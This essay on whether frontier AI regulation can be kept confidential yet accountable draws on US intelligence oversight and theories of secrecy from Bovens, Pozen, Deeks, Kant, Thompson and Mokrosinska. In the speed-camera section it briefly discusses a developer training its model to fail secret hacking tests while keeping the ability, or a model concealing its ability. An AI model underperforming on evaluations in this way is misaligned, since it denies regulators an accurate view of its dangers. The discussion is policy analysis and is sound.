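# Oversight of secret government activities as a model for confidential AI regulation

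## Why rules for frontier AI might be kept confidential

Confidential AI regulation is regulation of artificial intelligence in which a government, or a company it supervises, keeps some of the rules, evidence or decisions from the public. It comes up mostly for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that develop them. These models can find holes in computer networks and answer hard questions in biology, so the information a regulator needs about them would sometimes be useful to an attacker. The United States has taken a first, voluntary step toward this kind of regulation. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count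 as "covered frontier models".

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because people who cannot see a rule cannot tell whether it is good or whether anybody follows it. Democracies have long had this problem with their spy agencies, and the United States has relied on one approach to it since the mid-1970s. Whether that approach suits AI depends first on what would be kept secret, since "AI information" can mean anything from a file of numbers to a legal definition.

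### Four kinds of information

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computers has the model. The methods, meaning the recipes by which a company trains it, are worth almost as much, because a rival can use them to build its own. Publication would hurt the developer first: a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion by the estimate in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models. It could hurt strangers as well, since whoever runs a copy can strip out the developer's safeguards, and nobody is watching what the copy does. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The argument for secrecy concerns models with dangerous abilities, not weights as such.)

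Theft is a real threat, though the known cases are less serious than the theft of a model's weights would be. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal xAI models. According to AI Frontiers, neither case involved stolen weights.

Keeping a model's weights secret does most of the public little harm, because few people could use them. Secrecy about the models themselves is more harmful, because the public, lawmakers and outside auditors cannot tell what dangers an unreleased model poses. A model spends months inside the company before release, and in August 2025 OpenAI was holding back one that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An overseer could solve much of this problem if it knew the model existed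 and could run it, even without holding a copy.

Developers and government laboratories also run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model can, for example, help a novice culture a pathogen or break into a company's network. A full record contains the tasks, the prompts that worked and the model's answers. Where the model did well, parts of that record amount to instructions for an attack, so publishing them puts possible victims at risk. Publishing the tasks also spoils the test, because later models may train on them. Secrecy, however, harms anyone who must decide how far to trust the model, such as the hospitals and banks that buy it, or other governments.

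The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car testing. The US road-safety regulator crashes cars into walls and publishes the data, whereas the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress started asking why. The comparison is a little unfair, because crash-test footage doesn't help anyone cause harm, while the details of an AI test might. But test results can be published without the methods. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and of the results, by the time they release a new frontier model, but lets them black out details that would endanger public safety.

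A security weakness in an AI system may be an ordinary software bug or a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model past its safeguards. Publishing the details of either before the developer has fixed it helps attackers, while publishing them afterwards mostly embarrasses the company. The case for secrecy therefore weakens with time, though more slowly than in ordinary software, because developers seldom fix a jailbreak completely. Meanwhile, secrecy harms customers, other companies with the same flaw, and anyone an incident has injured. California's rules are a compromise. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from January 2027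 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines the cases and removes the names.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, and Anthropic ended up cutting off every customer. A disagreement over a supposed jailbreak was part of the reason, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The dispute showed that a flaw can have large consequences even when there is no agreed way to measure its severity. News that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for this came only later.

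A regulator may also have reason to keep its own rules and thresholds confidential. A developer that knows exactly where a threshold lies can tune a model to score just under it, and if the threshold concerns hacking, publishing it might show foreign intelligence services which techniques worry the NSA. But secrecy harms the people who are affected by a rule and have not read it. The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the big companies have read the framework, but the preview largely left out open-source developers. RUSI objects to criteria that no one outside can see, not to governments inspecting models. It points to the European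 Union, whose AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models under powers set out in a published statute.

California also publishes its threshold, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Publishing this number reveals nothing sensitive because it measures computing power rather than any dangerous skill, which also makes it a crude proxy for danger. When state officials review the threshold, they must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are difficult if the threshold is classified. Under the federal order, a developer may ask the government whether its own model exceeds the threshold, but the answer applies only to that model and does not reveal the rule.

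Whole rules are the hardest item on this list to justify keeping secret. A rule can include the consequences of failing a test, and it is much harder to see why those should be hidden than why the test task should be.

### State secrets and company secrets

Two easily confused kinds of law allow someone to withhold this information: classification, which the state uses to protect its own secrets, and commercial confidentiality, which a company claims for itself.

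Congress has legislated on parts of classification, but presidents have more often made the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is damage to the national security, Secret if it is serious damage, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage. (Confidential with a capital letter is the lowest level, whereas confidential regulation in the ordinary sense may involve any of the three, or none.) At every level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about the level must use the lower one, and one who has significant doubt about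 the need to classify must not classify the information.

The information must also fall under one of eight subject headings, several of which fit AI easily, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. An official who cannot name an earlier date for release marks the information for declassification after 10 years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. Nobody may classify information to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. This ban applies to the purpose of classification, so a secret AI rule that happened to favour the companies that had read it would break the ban only if somebody had classified the rule for that reason.

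Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection, and only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority can make it. Derivative classification applies that decision to new documents. A person who restates classified information, or follows an official guide to what is classified, carries the marking over and needs no such authority. One original decision can therefore keep a great many documents from public view. For example, if a senior NSA official classifies a threshold for hacking ability as Secret, an analyst who writes a memo on how far a certain model exceeds the threshold must mark that part of the memo Secret, and so must anyone who paraphrases it.

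To read any of them, a person needs a security clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Under the Obama administration's order, a person has a need to know if someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function. Even a trustworthy journalist will normally not qualify. This is awkward for oversight, because the executive branch has the secrets and also decides who needs to see them.

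The federal government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so it ordinarily cannot classify model weights that a company keeps on its own servers, however dangerous the model.

Trade secrecy is the main protection for frontier AI developers' confidential information. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. Unlike classified information, it does not need an official's advance approval, and its disclosure does not have to threaten harm to the nation. It also has no expiry date, and its owner is free to publish it, whereas a person holding classified information is not.

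Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States. They must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. Public safety and national security are unusual grounds for a company to invoke. A firm can withhold a passage on national security grounds even if no government official has classified it.

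Both kinds of secrecy can also cover the same fact. When a company lets the government test an unreleased model under Executive Order 14409, the terms include confidentiality and intellectual-property protection. But the government produces the test result, so officials may be able to classify it. If they do, the company would need the result declassified before publishing it, and the government might need the company's consent, depending on the terms. An outside overseer could need both declassification and the company's consent.

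### How outsiders came to see American secrets

The American system for overseeing secret intelligence work came out of scandal. A 1949 law excused the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from disclosing its personnel, budget and operations. Two Senate subcommittees oversaw the agency. They met rarely and behind closed doors, typically with only the chair and the CIA director present, and kept no records of their discussions, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). Many senators preferred it that way. John Stennis, who later chaired one of the parent committees, interrupted one account of the agency's business to say, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know", according to the Senate history page *Church Committee Created*. Mike Mansfield of Montana first proposed a proper oversight committee in 1953, but the Senate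 voted him down by 59 to 27 in 1956.

Journalists and insiders ended this. In 1970 a former intelligence officer revealed that the army was running a secret domestic surveillance programme. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had violated its charter by spying on civil rights and antiwar activists nationwide. The next month the Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church of Idaho. In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee exposed, among much else, an FBI programme to cripple the civil rights and antiwar movements. In the Brennan Center's *Strengthening Intelligence Oversight*, one veteran of the inquiry recalled its overall assessment that the needs of national security had skewed the constitutional division of powers so far as to threaten it.

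On 19 May 1976 the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee of 15 members with authority over the CIA's budget and legislation. It limited membership to eight years to keep senators from becoming apologists for the agencies. The House created its own permanent committee in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to rule in closed session on applications for foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the country. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) lists the act among the reforms that the inquiry led to. Congress also established statutory inspectors general, investigators who work inside an agency but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The first group went into civilian departments in 1978, and the CIA got its own in 1989.

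*The “Grand Bargain” at Risk* (Goldsmith and Wittes, 2017) describes the settlement as a bargain in which the agencies keep their secrets and selected outsiders see them on the public's behalf. In Goldsmith and Wittes's account, the bargain had to keep the agencies within the law and convince a suspicious public that they were obeying it. It mostly did both, with lapses such as the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay on AI in national security, is more pessimistic about the outsiders. It argues that Congress has too few staff and too little expertise, and that the courts largely defer to the executive.

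In September 2026 the leading US AI companies agreed to a rough version of this idea. They signed a voluntary accord with the White House that commits them to embedding outside experts, with the power to blow the whistle, in their development work. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) traces the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who visit nuclear sites. The companies have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). It is unclear whether the same bargain would work for AI. The companies hire their own auditors, whereas the CIA did not choose Frank Church to investigate it, and most of the secrets belong to private firms. The Church Committee also began with abuses that newspapers had already reported, while an overseer of AI would often be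 looking for harm that has not happened yet.

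## Accountability when the public cannot see the information

Oversight of American spy agencies rests on the idea that an organisation can be accountable to people who never see most of what it does. Whether that makes sense depends on what accountability means, and people use the word for almost anything good, including openness, integrity and efficiency. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning.

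### What accountability requires

Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

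Bovens thinks accountability requires possible consequences for the actor, though some scholars think explanation, debate and judgement are enough. He argues that an actor with nothing to fear is only passing on information. The consequences can be informal and can come from outside the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish anyone but can report to a parliament, which can put pressure on a minister. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability.

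This definition doesn't require publicity. A legislative committee that questions a spy chief behind closed doors and can cut the agency's budget meets it in full. But the spy chief is then accountable to the committee, and the public has to take the committee's word for what it found. In a democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers and officials. Officials and ministers answer to the representatives, and citizens judge the government at elections. Secrecy can leave officials and ministers answerable to representatives while denying voters the information they need to judge the government.

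Bovens considers transparency a prerequisite for accountability, not a form of it. If an AI developer posts a 200-page safety report on its website, for example, a forum might find the report very useful, but nobody in particular has to read it, and the developer doesn't have to answer questions about it.

Internal control is different again. Suppose the developer also has a safety board, whose members the chief executive appoints and can dismiss. The board may do excellent work, and an engineer can be accountable to it, since Bovens accepts a superior as a forum. But if the question is whether the company is accountable, the board is part of the company. A forum that the actor commands can't hold that actor to account. (This last step extends Bovens's scheme. He says only that control is the broader idea, because it includes orders and financial incentives that nobody has to justify to a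 forum.)

### Deep and shallow secrets

People cannot ask questions about a programme they have never heard of. Legal scholar David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) therefore classifies secrets by what outsiders know about them. A secret is deep if outsiders don't know it exists, and shallow if they know that something is being withheld but not what it is.

The distinction goes back to the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied it to private dealings in 1988. An employee who knows that her boss held a meeting about her performance can at least ask what was said, but she can't ask if she doesn't know the meeting took place. The same is true of requests under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) notes that it is difficult to request a record without knowing that it exists.

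A government's secrets are more complicated than a boss's, because the same secret may be deep for some officials and citizens and shallow for others. Pozen replaces the two categories with a continuum and four variables, which he illustrates with an imagined CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister.

A secret's depth depends partly on how many people know it exists, because the more people know, the more likely it is that somebody leaks it or works it out. It also depends on what sorts of people know. In a CIA assassination plot, for example, the officers have similar training and strong habits of secrecy, whereas a few Justice Department lawyers, whose main duty is to enforce the law, might try to stop it. A handful of people with a different job can therefore make a secret much shallower. Depth also depends on how much people know, from a vague sense that something is going on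 to a good idea of what it is and how to find out more, and on how soon they know it. If the public learns of the plot just after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret, because nobody outside had a chance to influence the decision.

Two hypothetical regimes for testing frontier AI illustrate the variables. Under the Quiet Desk, a dozen intelligence officers test new models and privately press developers to delay the release of some. No published rule mentions the practice, and the few executives who know about it have signed nondisclosure agreements. Under the Sealed Test, a published statute requires developers to submit large models to a hacking test before release. The tasks and the pass mark are secret, but a legislative committee and outside auditors can see both, and the regulator publishes the number of failures every quarter.

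| | Quiet Desk | Sealed Test |
|---|---|---|
| How many people know of the secret | About 20 | Anyone who reads the statute |
| What sorts of people | Intelligence officers and a few executives | Officials, legislators, auditors, developers and the public |
| How much they know | The public knows nothing | The public knows that there is a test, what it is for and how many models fail; the committee and the auditors know the rest |
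| How soon they know | Years later, if somebody leaks | Before the first test |
| Depth | Very deep | Shallow |

Both regimes could use the same tasks. The Sealed Test gives an attacker little extra help, because knowing that a government tests models for hacking ability doesn't tell anyone how to hack. But that knowledge does let people object to the test or ask why so few models fail. This is roughly why Pozen finds deep secrecy much harder to defend than secrecy in general. The usual reasons for secrecy justify hiding a programme's contents, but seldom its existence. He acknowledges that some deep secrets are harmless and some shallow ones are very bad.

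A shallow regime can also contain a deep secret. Suppose the regulator running the Sealed Test quietly began using the results to decide which companies got government contracts. Everybody would know about the test, but nobody outside would suspect this use. Pozen calls this the problem of specification. How deep a secret is depends on how broadly one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans expected their government to be developing new weapons, but hardly any could have expected an atomic bomb. Pozen has no general solution. In practice, a published statute makes a secret shallow only for the uses a reader would expect.

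### Who can stand in for the public

Even under the Sealed Test, the public can't tell whether the tasks are any good, so somebody has to look on its behalf. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Ashley Deeks (2020), a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses "surrogates" to mean people and institutions that have access to secrets ordinary citizens can't see and can check the government in their place. Deeks writes that the executive branch misuses secrecy to hide bad policies, incompetence and illegality, and to avoid having to defend its decisions. People who can't check for these things themselves have to trust someone who can, which she calls "transitive trust".

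The traditional American surrogates for public oversight are the congressional intelligence committees, the federal courts, and whistleblowers and leakers. Deeks finds all of them inadequate. Legislators get little credit from voters for secret work, and some would rather not hear about a programme that might go wrong. As of 2017 the House committee had about two dozen staff to oversee an intelligence workforce of 107,000. The executive can also delay giving them information, and Congress once needed almost a year to obtain the military's rules on offensive cyber operations.

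Courts tend to defer to the executive and can hear only the cases that somebody brings, although Deeks considers the special surveillance court a credible check on surveillance. Leakers act sporadically, generally break the law and sometimes do real damage. Whistleblowers often suffer retaliation even when they follow the legal procedure.

Deeks proposes technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies as three further surrogates. The executive needs their help because technology companies run many of the systems that foreign hackers attack, states and cities run elections, and allies collect intelligence that the United States may lack. To get that help, the executive has to share secrets with them and persuade them that its information is sound. They often know the subject better than a legislator does, and they can object without revealing anything, by declining to cooperate.

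Their motives are mostly selfish, but Deeks doesn't see this as a great problem. A cybersecurity firm that acts on bad intelligence fails its customers, so it wants the intelligence to be accurate. It also doesn't want the public to associate it with illegal spying, which gives it a reason to resist doubtful requests. Technology companies have sued successfully for permission to disclose how many demands for user content the government sends them. They can even inform the older surrogates. Adam Schiff, then chair of the House Intelligence Committee, revealed in 2019 that he had first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns from a Microsoft representative's remarks at a security conference.

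Allies answer to their own laws and voters, which may limit what they help the United States do. Britain shared some intelligence in Iraq only on assurances that the United States would treat detainees humanely, and Germany refused to supply intelligence that would help the United States kill German nationals. States and cities have challenged some federal counterterrorism programmes. Deeks found few public examples of them challenging federal activities related to elections or hacking, so this part of her case rests more on what they could do than on what they have done.

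Nobody chose these surrogates to represent the American public, and they have their own policy preferences. Their influence lasts only as long as the executive needs them. Deeks calls her conclusions tentative because so much of the evidence is classified.

AI regulation is a harder case because the company checks the government in Deeks's examples, whereas a regulator of frontier AI is supposed to check the company. (Deeks turns to AI in *The Double Black Box*.) A developer has good reason to complain if its model fails a badly designed secret test, but little reason to speak up if its model passes a test that is too easy. Developers may therefore be good surrogates for challenging unfair regulation but very poor ones for exposing lax regulation.

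### The argument for confidential AI regulation

The case for confidential AI regulation needs four premises:

1. Publishing certain information about frontier AI would do serious harm.
2. An outsider can see that information without causing the harm.
3. The outsider is independent of the organisation it checks, competent to judge what it sees, and able to act on its judgement.
4. The public can tell whether the outsider is doing the job.

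If all four are true, a government can withhold information from the public and still be accountable for how it uses that information. In AI regulation, all four have to be true for both the developer, which answers to the regulator, and the regulator, which has to answer to somebody else.

The claim about harm holds better for test tasks than for whole rules, and where it is false the government should just publish.

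The risk of showing outsiders the information depends partly on how many people see it, since any of them could leak it. Deeks admits that her surrogates could too. Pozen's variables suggest limiting this risk by choosing a few people from different institutions over a larger number from the same one. For example, five intelligence officers and a judge are probably a better check than twenty intelligence officers.

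An overseer can lack independence, competence or the ability to act while having the other two. For example, a legislator from the opposition party may be independent but unable to tell a good evaluation of a model from a bad one, while a consultant paid by the developer may be able to judge the evaluation but not be independent.

From outside, a committee that works hard in a closed room looks the same as one that does nothing. The overseer is itself an actor in Bovens's sense, so it needs a forum too. If that forum also met in secret, it would need its own overseer, and so on without end unless the public could judge one of the overseers. The public could do this without seeing the secrets, by learning how many files the overseer requested, how many the agency refused to hand over, how often the overseer objected and whether anything changed.

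The argument shows at most that secret regulation can be accountable. It doesn't show that citizens have consented to it or that the regulation will be good. Pozen sets out the familiar objection that fewer mistakes come to light when fewer people can criticise a policy, even if officials are perfectly honest.

The premises about the outsider yield five conditions of oversight. The list is this reference's own working checklist, not an established standard.

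- Access: the overseer can see what it asks for, and not only what the overseen organisation chooses to show it. This comes from premise 2.
- Independence: the overseen organisation can't pick, dismiss or defund the overseer. This and the next two conditions come from premise 3.
- Expertise: the overseer understands the material well enough to notice what is wrong or missing.
- Power to impose consequences: the overseer can penalise or block the conduct, or can reliably get someone else to do so.
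- Public visibility: outsiders learn enough about the overseer's own work to judge it. This comes from premise 4.

In practice, a forum needs access, expertise and power to meet Bovens's definition, because without them it can't get an explanation, question it or impose consequences. Independence and visibility go beyond his definition, which allows a forum to be a boss or a committee that nobody ever hears from. For Bovens, accountability either exists or doesn't, but its adequacy is a matter of degree. The five conditions concern adequacy, so an overseer can meet one well and another badly.

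Access, independence and expertise can also conflict. Deeks notes that legislators may avoid challenging the executive for fear of losing intelligence that it has no obligation to share, so protecting their access makes them less independent. Term limits on the intelligence committees protect independence but reduce expertise, because members leave just as they are starting to understand the work. An overseer of frontier AI would face the same conflict between independence and expertise when hiring, because many of the people who know these models best work for the companies that build them.

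## Can citizens authorise secrets they cannot know?

Even if an overseer confirms that officials are handling secrets properly, citizens may not have agreed to the secrecy. It isn't obvious that they can, since they would be agreeing to something they haven't seen. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that citizens can approve a kind of secret without knowing the particular secrets. His argument is easiest to follow after a stricter one that Immanuel Kant published in 1795.

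### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant proposed a test for political actions that affect other people's rights. Under this test, an action is unjust if announcing the principle behind it, which Kant calls a maxim, would defeat the action's purpose. For example, a state might act on the principle that it may break any promise to an ally whenever its own survival seems to require it. If it announced this, it would soon have no allies. It therefore has to hide the principle, and Kant takes this as a sign that the principle is wrong.

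The test is a thought experiment, so nobody has to publish anything. Failing it shows that a principle is unjust, but passing it doesn't show that the principle is just because, as Kant admitted, a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans.

Taken literally, the test rules out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes police planning a surprise raid on a local mafia. If they announced the date, the gangsters would hide, yet few people would call the raid unjust. One solution is to apply the test to a more general principle, such as "the police may raid criminal gangs without warning", which the police can announce without spoiling any raid.

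But this makes the test too easy to pass. The philosopher David Luban pointed out in 1996 that the more general a principle's wording, the less likely it is that publishing the principle will defeat it. Kant never said how general the wording should be. The encyclopedia adapts an example of Luban's in which the courts secretly aim at social peace but let people believe that they aim at justice, because people then accept their rulings. The courts couldn't announce that, but they could announce that officials may sometimes mislead the public about which of several legitimate goals they are pursuing, and the deception would survive.

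As a repair, Luban also suggested that if publishing a principle would defeat it, this is a sign of injustice only when the people who would defeat it have, at least in part, good moral reasons for doing so. The allies of the promise-breaking state have good moral reasons to leave, but the gangsters have none for escaping the raid.

### Speed cameras and AI tests

Suppose a town publishes a speed limit of 50 km/h and enforces it with hidden cameras. Publishing a map of the cameras would defeat their purpose, because drivers would brake at each one and then speed up again. Drivers who would use the map that way want to break a rule they know about, which isn't a good moral reason for wanting the map. The town can still announce that it uses hidden cameras, which probably makes them work better.

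A second town fines anyone who exceeds a speed limit that only the police know. If the aim is safe driving, publishing the limit ought to help. If publishing it would defeat the aim, the town probably wants the revenue from the fines, and drivers would have strong reasons to resist.

The second town could argue that drivers are more careful when they don't know the limit, because those who know it drive right up to it. The town could announce this policy without defeating it, so a sufficiently general version of Kant's test doesn't rule out the hidden limit. The more basic problem is that a driver can't reliably obey a number she doesn't know, argue that it is too low for the road, or tell whether the police applied the same number to her neighbour.

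Suppose a government publishes a rule that developers must delay any model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, but keeps its test questions secret. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability, much as drivers slow down only where they know there is a speed camera. The secrecy does little harm to a developer that only wants to comply, since it can write its own test of the same ability.

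The comparison with hidden cameras is limited because a speedometer and a speed camera both measure speed, but two tests of hacking ability may measure different things. A published threshold of "60% of the tasks" would mean little to anyone who hadn't seen the tasks, so the government would have to describe the ability in words and probably publish some old tasks.

A secret threshold, like the NSA's under Executive Order 14409, resembles a hidden speed limit. One reason for secrecy is that a developer might otherwise tune its model to score just below the threshold, but this reason is weak. Such a model may really lack the ability being tested, in which case it is like a car driving just under the limit. If it has the ability and conceals it, keeping the test questions secret makes the concealment harder, even when the threshold is public. A better reason is that publishing the threshold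 could help foreign intelligence services, although this applies mainly to a detailed threshold and not to a general description.

The order is milder than the hidden speed limit because participation is voluntary and a developer can ask about its own model. Phoning the police to ask whether 60 is allowed on a road would similarly help a driver, but nobody else would learn whether the limit was sensible.

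### Thompson's argument

Kant treats the need to hide a policy as evidence against it. Thompson is more interested in policies that are legitimate but need secrecy. Citizens can't judge these in the usual way because, as Thompson puts it in a passage quoted in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009), "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Thompson's answer depends on four premises.

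Some government policies work only if they are kept secret. A HuffPost essay on government secrecy gives the example of tapping a suspected terrorist's phone to identify his co-conspirators. If the law required the government to tell the suspect beforehand so that he could challenge the wiretap, the wiretap would be pointless.

The second premise is that citizens can debate and approve a category of secrets without learning the secrets themselves. For example, they can discuss whether the police should be able to tap phones secretly with a judge's permission without knowing whose phones would be tapped. This requires what Thompson calls second-order publicity, meaning publicity about the decision to keep something secret. *Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) reports that Thompson requires officials to admit that they are using secrecy, give their reasons in terms of general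 policy, and disclose the process by which they adopt and pursue secret policies.

Rahul Sagar's critical article *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) quotes an earlier version of the condition, from Thompson's book with Amy Gutmann, *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Under that version, the government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details after officials have carried it out.

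The third premise is that the approval must bind officials. Citizens who approve secret wiretaps on terrorist suspects haven't approved wiretaps on journalists, so an official who orders one acts without authority, even if nobody finds out. The fourth premise is that somebody can check whether officials have stayed within the approved category, because otherwise the limit wouldn't constrain them in practice.

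If all four premises are true, the argument deals with two problems that Thompson distinguishes. Citizens can't authorise what they know nothing about, and they can't hold officials to account for it. Approving the category is supposed to solve the first problem, and the limits and checks are supposed to solve the second.

None of this works for deep secrets, since people can't approve a category they have never heard of. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in 1874. He thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. Some official practices look like Sidgwick's idea but are compatible with Thompson's. For example, when somebody requests a record, an American agency may refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy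 argues that a government can openly defend even this practice, as long as people can debate the permissible grounds for it and procedures exist to check its use.

### Mokrosinska's defence of state secrecy

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that citizens can't authorise policies whose content they don't know. Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, thinks they can, even without second-order publicity.

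Her argument rests on the common view that a law binds people because of who made it and how, not because its content is good. People who disagree about justice still need a single set of rules, and they can get one by accepting a procedure for making them. On this view, citizens authorise the procedure and its limits, not each result. A policy that the government adopts by the right procedure and within those limits is therefore authorised whether or not citizens know about it.

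These limits can be substantive, such as a ban on policies that violate equality, or procedural, such as a list of the areas in which officials may classify information. People must also know the rules that are meant to guide their conduct. A foreign espionage programme guides spies, so spies have to know about it, but other citizens don't have to.

Mokrosinska excludes deep secrets from her defence. An order to keep away from certain information can't guide people who don't know the order exists, and they can't hold anyone to account for it. Her example is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. Its secrecy was undemocratic even if justified, just as breaking into a car remains wrong even when someone does it to get an accident victim to hospital.

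She returned to emergencies in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, where she argues that necessity gives a government no authority to violate the principles that normally limit it. If people are later glad that it violated them, they have "vindicated" its conduct, a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen. But vindication doesn't justify the conduct, because a justification has to rest on reasons that were available beforehand. A regulator that kept a secret nobody had approved couldn't gain the authority to keep it by showing afterwards that the secret was useful.

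Mokrosinska is right that people accept many rules they have never read. Few voters could describe their country's tax code, but any of them could look it up and complain to the others. A secret policy also has authority only if it stays within the limits, and citizens can't see whether it does. She accepts that this is a serious problem and turns to second-order publicity and oversight committees to help with it. She and Thompson therefore both think citizens need to know that secrecy exists, and they disagree mostly about why.

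For AI regulation, her argument supports keeping test questions secret. It supports keeping a threshold secret only if every developer the threshold is meant to guide can read it, including a small group that gives its models away.

### Categories that limit nobody

Approving a category achieves little if officials can fit anything they like into it. Chinen repeats a complaint by the writer Patrick Keefe that people treat national security as an absolute and don't examine what it consists of. Sagar adds that giving reasons for a secret can itself reveal something. The executive decides how much it can safely say, so the reasons tend to be very general. For about half a century, American governments refused to publish even the total intelligence budget because, they said, it would endanger "sources and methods". (Congress passed a law in 2007 that required annual publication of a total.)

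Restricting secrecy to "exceptional" cases in law doesn't necessarily limit it. The British government can veto a disclosure under the freedom of information law in "exceptional circumstances", and has used this power to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, remarked that such disclosures seemed always to be exceptional by definition. The Blog of the APA post gives a reason to expect this. Once a rule allows exceptions for serious enough threats, each unforeseen threat becomes an argument for lowering the threshold.

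Chinen replies by considering intelligence methods and sources separately. Some methods are already common knowledge, and some are hard to evade even for a target who knows about them. A source matters only as much as the intelligence it provides, which in turn matters only as much as it influences policy. When officials can't satisfactorily answer questions about these points, he thinks citizens should heavily discount the case for secrecy.

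The same approach would work for AI. "National security information about AI" could cover almost anything, whereas "questions currently in use in hacking tests" covers very little. One way to check a category is to look for information that officials would like to withhold but that the category doesn't cover. The hacking-test category leaves out plenty, including the pass rate and the consequences of failing.

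Citizens can't foresee every use of a policy, even a narrowly worded one. As Mokrosinska notes, Thompson himself admitted that people who judge a policy in general terms often miss what is controversial about a particular application. Citizens who approved secret hacking tests might not imagine that the regulator would let a favoured company retake one five times, and only someone with access to the records would notice if it did.

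### Overseers who work in secret

If that somebody also works in secret, citizens need a reason to trust them too. Sagar set out this problem in the 2007 article and again in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He thinks that giving a secret committee the final say moves the danger of abuse from the executive to the committee.

Ordinary legislatures have a protection that Alexander Hamilton described in *The Federalist*. Among so many members, there will surely be one sharp enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to tell the voters. On a secret committee this member has to keep quiet, because letting any one person publish the secrets would defeat the purpose of entrusting them to the group. The committee then needs some way to settle disagreements, presumably a majority vote. A majority from the president's party may cover up for the president, while a majority from the other party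 may reveal secrets that embarrass the president but are necessary for national security.

Sagar accepts that such committees may sometimes work well, but argues that citizens won't know when they do. He points to Europe, where some countries gave legislatures and courts more access to secret intelligence than the United States did. Yet in 2006 a Council of Europe committee reported that some member states had knowingly colluded in unlawful American operations to secretly detain and transfer prisoners.

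Mokrosinska collects several replies. Opposition parties can have seats on the committee, and in Germany the majority and the minority take turns chairing it. A panel of independent experts could replace the politicians, an idea she credits to Sagar himself. A second body could also review the first, which would give the first a reason to behave responsibly.

Under these arrangements, more people with opposing interests would have to stay silent for an abuse to continue. Citizens can know this without seeing any files, although it isn't the evidence that Sagar wants. Most people trust a bank's audited accounts in roughly this way. But that trust also depends on bad auditors sometimes getting caught, and bad overseers are unlikely to be caught if nobody ever opens their files. Sagar thinks democracies end up relying on leaks.

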